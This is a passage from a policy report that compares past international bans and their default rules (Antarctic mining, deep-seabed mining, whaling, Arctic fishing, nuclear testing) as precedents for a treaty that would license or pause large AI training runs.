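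Countries also struggled to agree on other Antarctic issues in 2026. At the annual meeting in Hiroshima in May, China and Russia blocked stronger protection for emperor penguins despite support from most other states, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). The meeting also failed to agree on giving Canada, Belarus and Turkey a vote, the Japanese news agency Jiji reported in *La Conférence internationale sur l’Antarctique s’achève sur de nombreux désaccords*. That autumn, the separate commission that manages Antarctic marine life failed to create a new protected area for the tenth year in a row, Heath reported in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (2026).

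None of these disputes was about mining, and the ban remained in force. Because decisions require unanimity, China or Russia can block new protections, but neither could remove the ban without the consent of every other Consultative Party. There was also some progress on openness. Walters, in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026), described how Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pushed for the unusually early publication of the Hiroshima meeting's report.

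### How much an industry that never began can prove

Antarctica shows that rival states can write detailed rules for an activity before it starts. The United States and the Soviet Union did so during the Cold War, together with countries that disputed each other's territorial claims. But they finished the text 18 years after companies first inquired about mining, and the rules never entered into force. An industry moving as quickly as AI would not have waited that long. At the current rate of growth, frontier training runs would become about 25 times larger in two years. Deep-seabed mining, where states chose to keep working on the rules, is a longer test of regulating an activity before it starts.

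The case also shows that an attempt at regulation can fail without leading to unregulated activity. When CRAMRA collapsed, governments already had a voluntary halt, a small group of states used to meeting every year or two, and no industry demanding permission to continue. If mines had been operating in 1989, rejecting the convention might have left them running without rules. Rejecting a licensing system for AI in the hope of getting a ban carries the same risk, because companies are already training large models and would carry on while governments negotiated.

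Australia and France used their vetoes to get a stronger agreement, although the usual worry is that a veto lets the least willing state weaken one. A state that wanted no limits could have blocked the convention just as easily, and the result would then have depended on what the others were prepared to do next. The Protocol later made the ban the default, so a government unhappy with it has to persuade the others to agree on something new. The MIRI draft likewise makes a ban the default for large training runs.

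The Antarctic case cannot show whether such a default would survive a strong reason to break it. No government has had to give up a profitable mine there, or watch a rival gain a military advantage from one. The ban has been in force since 1998, and its members have given up almost nothing to keep it. A large, accessible oil field would be a much better test, though it would still differ from a training run in ways that a later section examines. The case also cannot settle whether regulating an activity encourages it, because the convention never took effect and no company ever applied for a permit.

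## Why the rules for mining the deep seabed are still unfinished

Companies have surveyed the deep seabed for decades in the hope of selling its minerals, whereas nobody was waiting to mine in Antarctica. This makes the seabed a harder test of whether states can agree on rules before an industry starts. Governments have discussed the rules since the late 1960s. They declared that the minerals belong to humanity and set up an international body under a treaty to issue permits. That body has let companies explore since 2001, but governments still have not agreed on rules for commercial mining. The United States, which never joined the treaty, is preparing to issue permits on its own.

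Most of the interest is in polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock on the seabed that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The main target is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a vast area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

### The 1969 moratorium and the common heritage

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that countries with advanced technology might divide the ocean floor among themselves. He proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. Two years later the UN General Assembly declared that states and companies must not exploit the deep seabed until there was an international system to govern it. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States and the Soviet Union voted against it. Such resolutions do not bind states, so the moratorium had little force against the countries most able to break it.

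Nobody went on to mine the seabed commercially, but the resolution probably had little to do with that. Several groups of companies tested equipment in the 1970s. Metal prices then fell, and lifting nodules from four kilometres down or deeper no longer looked profitable.

In 1970 the Assembly adopted the common heritage principle with no votes against, and this time the United States voted in favour. States could agree on it partly because it left open who would run the mines and how states would share the money.

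### What industrial states rejected, and what they got in 1994

Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) bars states from claiming any of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and requires them to share the financial benefits of mining fairly. It also created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted a contract had to propose two sites of similar value. The Authority would grant it one and reserve the other for the Enterprise or a developing country.

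Industrial states objected most to other parts of the system. Companies would have to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise if it could not buy similar equipment elsewhere. A ceiling on production, tied to world demand for nickel, would protect countries that mined on land. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the system, and changes ratified by three-quarters of the parties could eventually bind the rest. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention. The United Kingdom and West Germany did not sign either, and several other industrial states signed without ratifying.

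By November 1993, 60 states, nearly all of them developing countries, had ratified the convention, enough for it to enter into force a year later. The Authority was about to open without the states expected to pay for most of it or the companies that knew how to mine. Governments therefore rewrote Part XI in an agreement adopted in July 1994. It removed the production ceiling, the compulsory sale of technology and the power to impose changes after a review. The Enterprise would have to start with joint ventures and operate on commercial principles. The main consumers of metals and the main investors in seabed mining also gained the power to block many decisions of the Authority's Council.

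Most industrial states then joined, but the United States did not, even though other governments had rewritten the treaty largely to satisfy its objections. It signed the 1994 agreement, but more than thirty years later the Senate has still not approved it or the convention. The Authority still keeps a place open for the United States. Members elected half of the Council in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), a detailed record of the meetings.

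### Why a company may explore but not mine

The Authority treats exploration and exploitation, or commercial mining, as separate activities. It adopted exploration rules for nodules in 2000 and for two other kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012. An exploration contract gives a company or government agency the sole right to survey an area, normally for 15 years, and priority if it later applies to mine there. The holder must give up part of some areas as it learns more about them. A member state must sponsor the holder and take responsibility for supervising it. The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors by July 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

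Mining requires a new application and a separate set of rules, usually called the Mining Code. In July 2025 the Council finished going through the draft's 107 regulations line by line, but they were still far from final, as Bottollier-Depois (2025) reported in *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*.

Members still have not agreed on how to share the income from mining or how to compensate countries whose mines on land would lose business. Some members want mining companies to pay for environmental damage that nobody yet knows how to measure. Members also disagree about which state should be able to sponsor a company. The Metals Company (TMC), which is based in Canada, explores through subsidiaries sponsored by the Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga. A sponsor is supposed to have "effective control" of the company, but neither UNCLOS nor the 1994 agreement defines the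 term.

The voting rules make it easy to leave such questions open. The Council has 36 members and can adopt mining rules only by consensus, so any member can block them. No company has yet sought permission to mine without these rules, so their absence has worked as an undeclared ban, and governments that oppose mining have not needed to win a vote for a moratorium.

The rules can be delayed without anyone intending it. In July 2026 the Council discussed which technical standards must be ready before anyone applies to mine. African states wanted standards for inspections and remote monitoring. The Netherlands asked for one on effective control, and Germany thought more were needed in general. China warned against expanding the list indefinitely. The requests for more standards were reasonable, but each would push back the first application.

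Contractors have begun to lose interest. The chair of the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, its expert body, said that many were spending far less on exploration than they had planned, and that they blamed the missing rules. Contractors have an obvious reason to say this, but their spending cuts make it more credible.

### The deadline Nauru set

The 1994 negotiators foresaw that the Council might never finish the rules, so they included what is now called the two-year rule. If a company intends to apply for permission to mine, its sponsoring state can ask the Council to complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application based on the treaty and whatever rules exist.

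Nauru (now listed at the Authority as Naoero) made this request in June 2021 on behalf of TMC's subsidiary Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). The Council missed the deadline of 9 July 2023. A company could then apply without waiting for the rules, though the missed deadline did not allow anyone to start mining. Some members read the words "provisionally approve" as an instruction, while others thought that the Council could still refuse an application.

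The difference mattered because an application can be much harder to stop than the rules. A single state can block the rules, but if the Legal and Technical Commission recommends approving a mining plan, the Council can normally reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. With all 36 members voting, that would take at least 24 votes. Three of the groups have only four members each, so two supporters in one of them could save the plan even if every other member voted against it.

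The Council responded that nobody should mine commercially until the rules were in place. In July 2023 it set a new, non-binding target of 2025, which it also missed. Nobody has tested the clause, because NORI never applied. The company had announced that it would apply in June 2025, but by then TMC had decided to seek permission from the United States instead.

### The campaign for a pause

Nauru's request also gave opponents of mining a date to organise around. Palau, Fiji and Samoa formed an alliance for a moratorium in 2022, and France went further that year by calling for a ban. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, supported a moratorium or precautionary pause. The environmental group WWF said in blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) that Mauritius, Mozambique and Congo were among the latest to join.

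That is still only about a quarter of the Authority's members. The campaign has not won a formal moratorium, but its supporters can help prolong the undeclared one. They mainly argue that scientists know too little about deep-sea life to predict how mining would affect it. Nodules take millions of years to form, so animals that live on them would lose their habitat more or less permanently. TMC replies that the world needs the metals and that mining nodules would do less damage than mining on land.

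Most supporters want the pause to last until scientists understand the risks, which raises the question of how much understanding is enough. In July 2026, Vanuatu put this question to the Authority's Assembly, where all members sit. Its summary of the informal talks distinguished the best science available, which might still be very poor, from enough science to make a decision. Members did not agree on a standard and will return to the subject in 2027. A pause on AI training until alignment is solved would need a similar standard.

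Opponents of a moratorium argue that delay only drives mining outside the Authority's control. TMC's history partly supports them. The company worked within the system for more than a decade, then left after the Council missed its deadline. But of the 21 contractors' parent companies, only TMC is known to have done this. In July 2026 a German federal institute and a Chinese state association asked to extend their exploration contracts. Most contractors have sponsors that belong to UNCLOS, and American law authorises only US citizens and companies to mine. The delay gave TMC a reason to leave, but TMC could leave only because the United States was willing to license it.

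Even finished rules might not have kept TMC in the system. If they had been strict or expensive, the company could still have chosen the American terms.

### The permits sought under American law

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as an interim measure while governments negotiated UNCLOS. The United States regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or navigation, so it claims the right to license its own citizens to mine without claiming the seabed itself. The law had been largely dormant for decades when President Trump signed an executive order on 24 April 2025 to speed up permits. TMC's US subsidiary applied within days.

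In January 2026 the responsible agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. TMC submitted a combined application the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Three other companies have applied for exploration licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

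News reports have sometimes confused the stages. After certifying an application, NOAA must still publish a draft environmental study, take public comments and finish the study before deciding on a permit. The headline of Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) referred to a permit decision, but Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* makes clear that the decision expected by mid-December was only about certification. Leases in American waters are separate, because the Authority has no role there.

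| What the United States is considering or has granted | Where | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TMC's combined exploration licence and mining permit | 65,000 km² of international seabed | Certification decision expected by mid-December |
| TMC's separate exploration licence | 122,000 km² of international seabed | Certified in May; no licence reported |
| Exploration leases | About 127,000 km² of US federal waters | Awarded |

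The figures for TMC's separate application come from Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), whose headline also wrongly calls certification approval. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) reports that the leases followed a $6 million bid by a private company.

TMC expects a final decision on its combined application by the end of March 2027, but the government has promised less. *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a post by van Dyke on a blog that favours mining, quotes a senior NOAA official as saying that the first mining permit would come within 12 months. Courts could delay this. Two conservation groups sued in September, claiming that NOAA had certified an exploration application without letting the public see the relevant documents (Center for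 Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

The legality of an American permit under international law is disputed. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, has said that mining outside the system would violate international law. Because the United States has not joined UNCLOS, her argument depends largely on showing that the common heritage principle has become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The United States voted for the principle in 1970, which supports her case, but its consistent objections to Part XI weaken it.

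TMC faces a more practical problem in countries that have joined UNCLOS, which bars its parties from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules. TMC's main engineering partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland, which is a party. If enough parties refused to let their companies supply ships, process the nodules or buy the metal, an American permit would be worth much less.

### The Authority after its 2026 meetings

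The Council of the International Seabed Authority met in March and July 2026 without completing the rules. After the March meeting, the Authority announced that its staff would prepare a revised text for July. The Council worked through that text and made progress on issues such as test mining. It gave members until 1 October to send written proposals and will meet again in March and July 2027, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 24 July 2026* (2026). The Council set no new date for adopting the rules and has approved no mining.

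Members agreed that only the Authority could regulate mining on the international seabed, but not on how to respond to the American applications. The Assembly considered asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for its opinion on mining outside the system. It reached no consensus, and Malta will coordinate further work on the possible questions. The American delegation, attending as an observer, said the United States had not yet approved any application.

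TMC's plans overlap with its own subsidiaries' contracts with the Authority. Greenpeace argues that data collected under those contracts helped to prepare the American applications. In January 2026 the Authority asked all 21 contractors to report anything that might put them in breach of their obligations, and all of them said they had nothing to report. NORI and TMC's Tongan subsidiary then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber and asked it to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July, while the case continued, the Chamber ordered the Authority to explain its procedure to the two companies and told both sides not to make the dispute worse.

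Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract. Several states insisted that this did not settle whether the company had complied. There is a good argument for keeping the two questions separate, because the Authority had not finished its inquiry, and refusing the extension would have punished NORI before the Authority had decided that it did anything wrong. But the extension also let TMC pursue an American permit without giving up its place in the international system.

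### What deadlines and outsiders mean for an AI treaty

The two-year rule put pressure on negotiators but could not make them agree. It seems to have helped both sides, since work on the Mining Code and the campaign against mining both intensified after 2021. A deadline matters mostly because of what happens when states miss it. Under the treaty, mining might go ahead if they missed this one, but the Council did what it could to avoid that, and no company forced it to decide.

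Governments can also avoid setting a deadline. The Moon Agreement of 1979 describes the Moon and its resources as common heritage, but postpones the mining rules until exploitation is "about to become feasible". The agreement entered into force in 1984 with five parties and still has fewer than twenty. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. Nobody has started writing the rules, and in 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they extract in space. Postponing the rules did not make the agreement acceptable to the countries most likely to mine. The seabed treaty, by contrast, has a working institution and more than 170 members, even though its rules are incomplete.

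A licensing treaty for large training runs could easily take longer to finish than governments expected. The International Seabed Authority's contractors cannot mine until its rules are finished, but AI companies could keep training while governments negotiated a treaty. Governments that wanted delay to favour caution would first have to agree to forbid runs above a certain size without a licence, and could then negotiate the details while the ban was in force. Getting companies to accept this would be harder than it was for the seabed, where nobody was mining when governments adopted the principle.

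TMC's move also shows that a country outside a treaty can weaken it without mining anything itself. The company needed only a US subsidiary to seek a permit that the Authority could not give it. An AI developer might likewise set up a subsidiary in a country that had not joined an AI treaty, although it would also need chips there. Members could discourage this by refusing to deal with any part of the company. Members of the seabed treaty have the legal basis for such a refusal, but by the end of the July 2026 meetings they had not agreed to use it together.

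## What became of temporary bans on whaling, Arctic fishing and nuclear tests

A pause on AI training might collapse early or never end. Earlier temporary bans have lasted anywhere from a few years to several decades. Governments agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990, but the ban is still in force. Nine countries and the European Union have closed the central Arctic Ocean to commercial fishing until at least 2037. The first nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958 and resumed in 1961. They stopped again in the 1990s, and that halt has lasted about thirty years.

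### How whaling quotas failed

Governments founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to limit whale catches. At the peak in the 1960s, whalers still killed about 80,000 whales a year, according to Our World in Data, and countries exceeded their quotas. Governments reported their own catches, and some of the reports were false. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) puts the total Soviet catch at 534,204 whales. The Soviet Union never reported a third of them, 178,811, to the commission.

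In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. According to the editorial *Whither Whaling?*, the International Whaling Commission refused because it thought that regulating each species and stock separately was more practical. It reduced catches and adopted a new way of setting limits, but members struggled to agree on what the limits should be. The commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) gives two reasons. Scientists lacked the data that the method required, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, which better data could not settle.

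In 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit to zero. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes cast, or 24 out of 32, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

The whaling ban set catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* sets out the ban in paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, the commission's binding list of rules. The commission had to assess the effects of the zero limits "by 1990 at the latest" and consider setting other limits, but the paragraph has no expiry date. Hansard's *International whaling conference* records that in 1985 a British member of parliament asked whether the government would support moving the 1990 date to 1999. The minister replied that the zero limits were "of indefinite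 duration".

### Why the promised review did not lift the ban

The commission's scientists completed the work governments had asked for, but missed the 1990 deadline. They spent more than eight years developing a formula to calculate how many whales hunters could safely kill, based on estimates of whale numbers and past catches. It allowed fewer kills when the estimates were more uncertain.

By 1992 the commission had accepted a draft, but most members wanted a monitoring scheme in place before anyone used the draft. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that 16 of the 28 countries present voted for this condition and 11 abstained. Only Norway voted against it, because it wanted the moratorium to end immediately.

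Two years later, in its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), the commission accepted the finished formula but confirmed that nobody should use it until a complete management scheme, including international inspection, was part of the Schedule. The commission also noted that the Soviet Union had concealed large catches, which gave it good reason to insist on inspection.

Governments never finished the scheme. In 2001 they were still arguing about how many international observers to put on ships, how to track the ships, how quickly crews should report a kill and who should pay. They also hadn't agreed on whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, which would help inspectors trace illegal meat. The International Whaling Commission's *Chronological Overview* describes the talks as at an impasse by 2007.

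Each of these questions had a practical answer, but governments that opposed all whaling had little reason to look for one. They could ask for another safeguard, and the catch limits would stay at zero during the discussion. It is unclear from the official records how much of the delay was deliberate. The scientific condition for resuming whaling was largely met by 1994, but the ban continued because of a second condition that paragraph 10(e) did not mention.

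### How Norway, Iceland and Japan kept hunting

The moratorium never applied to every whaling country. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections, which exempted them. Peru soon withdrew its objection, but Norway kept its own. Norway stopped hunting after 1987, apart from small research catches, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut its ships out of American fishing grounds. It then began issuing permits under an article of the whaling convention that lets governments authorise killing whales for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. Japan left the convention in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters.

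Iceland had not objected in 1982, so the ban applied to it. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban in paragraph 10(e). The Dutch Treaty Database records that several governments protested and that Mexico refused to treat Iceland as a member. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

The table leaves out hunting by aboriginal communities, which the moratorium allows. Its figures for 1986 to 2005 are sums from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, with each Antarctic season counted under the year it began. The 2023 figure comes from Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*.

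| Year | Whales killed | Who killed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s peak | About 80,000 a year | Commercial fleets of many countries |
| 1986 | 6,361 | Mostly Soviet and Japanese fleets, exempt through objections |
| 1991 | 289 | Almost all by Japan, under research permits |
| 2005 | 1,924 | Two-thirds under research permits; nearly all the rest by Norway |
| 2023 | 844 | Countries with an objection or reservation, and non-members |

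Much of the decline in whaling came before the moratorium, because whalers had already killed most of the whales worth hunting. But the ban also seems to have reduced catches. Soviet and Japanese ships killed 4,969 whales in the Antarctic in 1986/87, and the next season's catch there was 273. The Soviet Union stopped even though its objection still allowed it to continue, so the legal rule cannot fully explain the drop. Catches then rose almost sevenfold between 1991 and 2005 as Japan and Norway made more use of their exemptions.

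Falling demand has helped to bring whale catches down again. People in Japan ate around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and now eat about 5,000, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026) reported that Iceland's whalers did not hunt in 2024 or 2025, partly because it was not profitable enough. They killed 80 fin whales in 2026, but the government plans to introduce a bill in spring 2027 that could end the hunt for good.

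After 40 years, neither supporters nor opponents of whaling have enough votes to change the commission's rules. When it met in Hobart, Australia, in the autumn of 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution that could have led to the return of commercial whaling. The resolution was off the agenda by the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). Opponents of whaling proposed a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which fell four votes short of the three-quarters it needed, the German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung reported in *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

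### A fishing ban before there was any fishing

The middle of the Arctic Ocean is outside every country's waters, and until recently it was frozen all year. By the time governments were negotiating a fishing agreement for it, up to 40% of it was open water in summer. According to IISD, which reports on international negotiations, the chair of the talks said nobody was known to have fished there commercially or was likely to soon.

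Canada, Denmark (for Greenland), Norway, Russia and the United States, the five countries with coasts on the central Arctic, signed a non-binding declaration in 2015. They brought in China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which might one day want to fish there. The ten parties finished the text of an agreement in November 2017 and signed it in October 2018. All ten had to ratify it before it could take effect, but it entered into force on 25 June 2021, less than three years after they signed.

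The parties promised not to fish commercially in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean for 16 years. They must run a joint scientific research programme and meet at least every two years to review the results. They also had three years to write rules for exploratory fishing, meaning small catches to find out what lives there. A party can allow its ships to fish commercially only under conservation rules set by a regional fisheries body or by the parties. Canada's fisheries minister called the agreement the first of its size to be made before any commercial fishing had begun in an area of the high seas, Sevunts reported in *Arctic nations and fishing powers sign 'historic' agreement on fishery*.

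After the first 16 years, the ban renews every five years unless a party objects, according to the Arctic Portal's summary of the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*. It could first lapse in June 2037. By then, research might show whether any stocks could support a fishery, but a government that wanted to fish could object without proving that fishing was safe. Its objection would also open the area to its competitors.

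Like the Antarctic mining ban, the Arctic fishing ban has so far required almost no sacrifice, which probably explains why ten parties with such different interests could agree to it. Nobody knows whether they would keep to it if valuable fish moved north.

### The first halt to nuclear testing

In autumn 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, stopped testing them while they negotiated a treaty. The halt was voluntary and had no inspectors. The United States first promised to stop for one year, then extended the promise to the end of 1959. When it expired, President Eisenhower said the country was free to test again but would announce its intention before resuming. None of the three countries tested for another 20 months.

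At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and dozens more that autumn, including the most powerful ever tested. One of its justifications was that France, an American ally outside the talks, had begun testing in 1960. Such a large series must have taken months to prepare, so Soviet engineers were almost certainly preparing for it while the halt was in force. The United States, which had prepared less, resumed testing within two weeks. President Kennedy said the following March that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

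The negotiators had failed to agree on how to check for underground tests. The instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

Later that year the negotiators gave up on a complete ban and prohibited only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The 1963 treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Explosions in the air release radioactive debris that aircraft and ground stations can detect far away. After excluding underground tests, the negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

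The limit has lasted for more than sixty years and greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It did much less to slow the arms race, because the nuclear powers carried out well over 1,000 more tests underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two countries had negotiated better ways to check compliance. Countries might likewise agree quickly to limit only the AI training that outsiders could easily see, but developers would then have good reason to move their work to wherever the limit did not apply.

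### The second halt, and the treaty that is not in force

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991 and the United States in 1992. The American halt began when Congress required a nine-month pause, which President Clinton extended. France paused in 1992, tested again in 1995 and 1996, then stopped. China also stopped in 1996.

These pauses gave governments time to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The Geneva talks required consensus and ended in August 1996 without reaching it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote, but they kept the requirement that 44 named states ratify it.

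The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. By late August 2026, 188 states in total had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*).

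Most of these states observe the ban anyway. India and Pakistan have kept to a voluntary halt since their tests in 1998, and North Korea, which last tested in 2017, announced one in 2018. More than 2,000 nuclear tests took place between 1945 and 1996, and fewer than 12 have taken place since, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). North Korea carried out six of the tests since 1996.

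Monitoring for nuclear tests is much better than it was in 1958. The treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide network of sensors, and its head, Robert Floyd, says the network can detect even a relatively small weapons explosion anywhere. The organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. Doubts remain about whether the network can detect very small explosions or those that a state tries to hide. The United States has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to help detect hidden tests. Engineers set off conventional explosives in a large cavity about 300 metres under Nevada, because a cavity muffles the shock waves that would reveal a test.

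The halt came under more strain in October 2025, when President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Later statements by his officials did not clarify whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of the missiles that carry the weapons (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first (WTOP News, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026). The Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi reported that a year after the order, the American government had still not made clear whether it would resume explosive tests.

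Russia's reply helps explain why the halt has held for so long. Each nuclear power can expect its rivals to test if it does. The older powers also have data from many earlier tests and can study their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, so another test would usually gain them less than it would have in 1961.

### Why it matters who has to act

| | Whaling | Central Arctic fishing | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Nuclear tests since the 1990s |
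|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned duration | No end date; review by 1990 | 16 years, until June 2037 | One year at first | Different in each country; nine months at first in the United States |
| Duration so far | 40 years | 5 years | Almost 3 years, then collapsed | About 30 years |
| Default at expiry | No expiry; the ban continues | Renewal for five years | Freedom to test | National pauses continue until a government ends them |
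| Route out | A three-quarters vote to lift it; an objection, a reservation or withdrawal for one state | One party objects to renewal | One government decides | One government decides |
| Checking | Mostly national reports; no agreed inspection scheme | Regular meetings and joint research | No inspectors | Worldwide sensors; no inspections yet |
| Who had to agree | Three-quarters of those voting | All ten parties | Three governments | Each government for itself; 44 named states for the treaty |

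The side that must act to change the status quo is usually at a disadvantage. Suppose 40 members of the whaling commission vote, 20 for whaling and 20 against, and any decision needs three-quarters, or 30 votes. Each side is ten votes short, so a ban that lasts until members vote to lift it would continue, while a ban that expires unless members vote to renew it would lapse. The whaling moratorium lasts until members lift it, so governments that wanted to keep it after 1990 did not have to win another vote. Supporters of Antarctica's mining ban have the same advantage.

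The size of this advantage depends on how many states it takes to end the ban. The Arctic fishing ban renews automatically unless any one party objects. A government can resume nuclear tests without anyone's permission, and the main deterrent is having to go first and accept the consequences, which did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming tests in 1961.

A default also does more to preserve the text of a ban than to make countries comply with it. The zero limits on whaling are still in the Schedule, but the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986. Each country used a lawful exemption or left the convention, though the International Court of Justice rejected Japan's use of research permits in the Antarctic. These countries are a small minority, and their hunting has not stopped several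 species from recovering. Exemptions would be much more dangerous in a treaty on AI training if a single forbidden run might cause a catastrophe.

A ban that is hard to lift may be harder to agree on. The whaling countries had expected the limits to be reconsidered once the science improved, and after 1990 they had reason to feel misled. By 1992 Norway and Iceland had set up a rival body with Greenland and the Faroe Islands. A government that knows this history might refuse to join a "temporary" pause on AI training unless it had its own way out, as each party to the Arctic agreement does. But an easy way out for every government would let the least patient one end the pause for all, a trade-off that a later section examines.

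## How a training run differs from a mineral deposit or a fish stock

Unlike seabed mining or whaling on the high seas, a training run takes place in a building, on the territory of a government that can tax it, inspect it or cut off its power. This limits what negotiators can learn from agreements on shared domains. Agreements on chemicals and nuclear material, which also cover facilities inside states, may be better guides.

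### What makes a resource common-pool

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if an owner can keep other people from using it. Both properties are matters of degree. A common-pool resource, such as fish in the open sea, is rival but hard to exclude people from. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) sets out the four possible combinations, following the political economist Elinor Ostrom.

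| | Does use leave less for others? | Can an owner keep others out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic and seabed minerals | Yes | Not easily, because no state's ownership is accepted | Common-pool resource |
| Whales on the high seas | Yes | No | Common-pool resource |
| AI chips | Yes, while someone is using them | Yes | Private good |
| A trained model whose parameters are secret | No | Yes, unless someone steals it | Club good, like a streaming service |
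| A trained model whose parameters are public | No | No | Public good |

Users of a common-pool resource tend to take too much. A whaler keeps all the profit from an extra whale but bears only part of the cost of a smaller population. If everyone holds back, there are more whales for everyone later. In laboratory experiments, people who anonymously share such a resource overuse it, but they take less once they can talk to each other, even when nobody enforces their promises.

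A large training run uses chips and electricity for a while, but unlike mining or fishing, it doesn't use up anything that a rival will need next year. Developers compete to be first, and one that holds back alone falls further behind. If they all hold back, the benefit is a lower risk of disaster, which is much harder to see than a recovering whale population and which some developers don't believe in.

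It is easier to control who uses chips than who hunts whales. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever has a chip can disconnect an unwanted user. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a problem for sharing computing power widely, because a resource that is easy to meter and withhold tends to end up controlled by a few. The same ease of control is an advantage for a treaty that limits training, but the advantage largely disappears once someone publishes or steals the finished model.

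### Where the comparison breaks down

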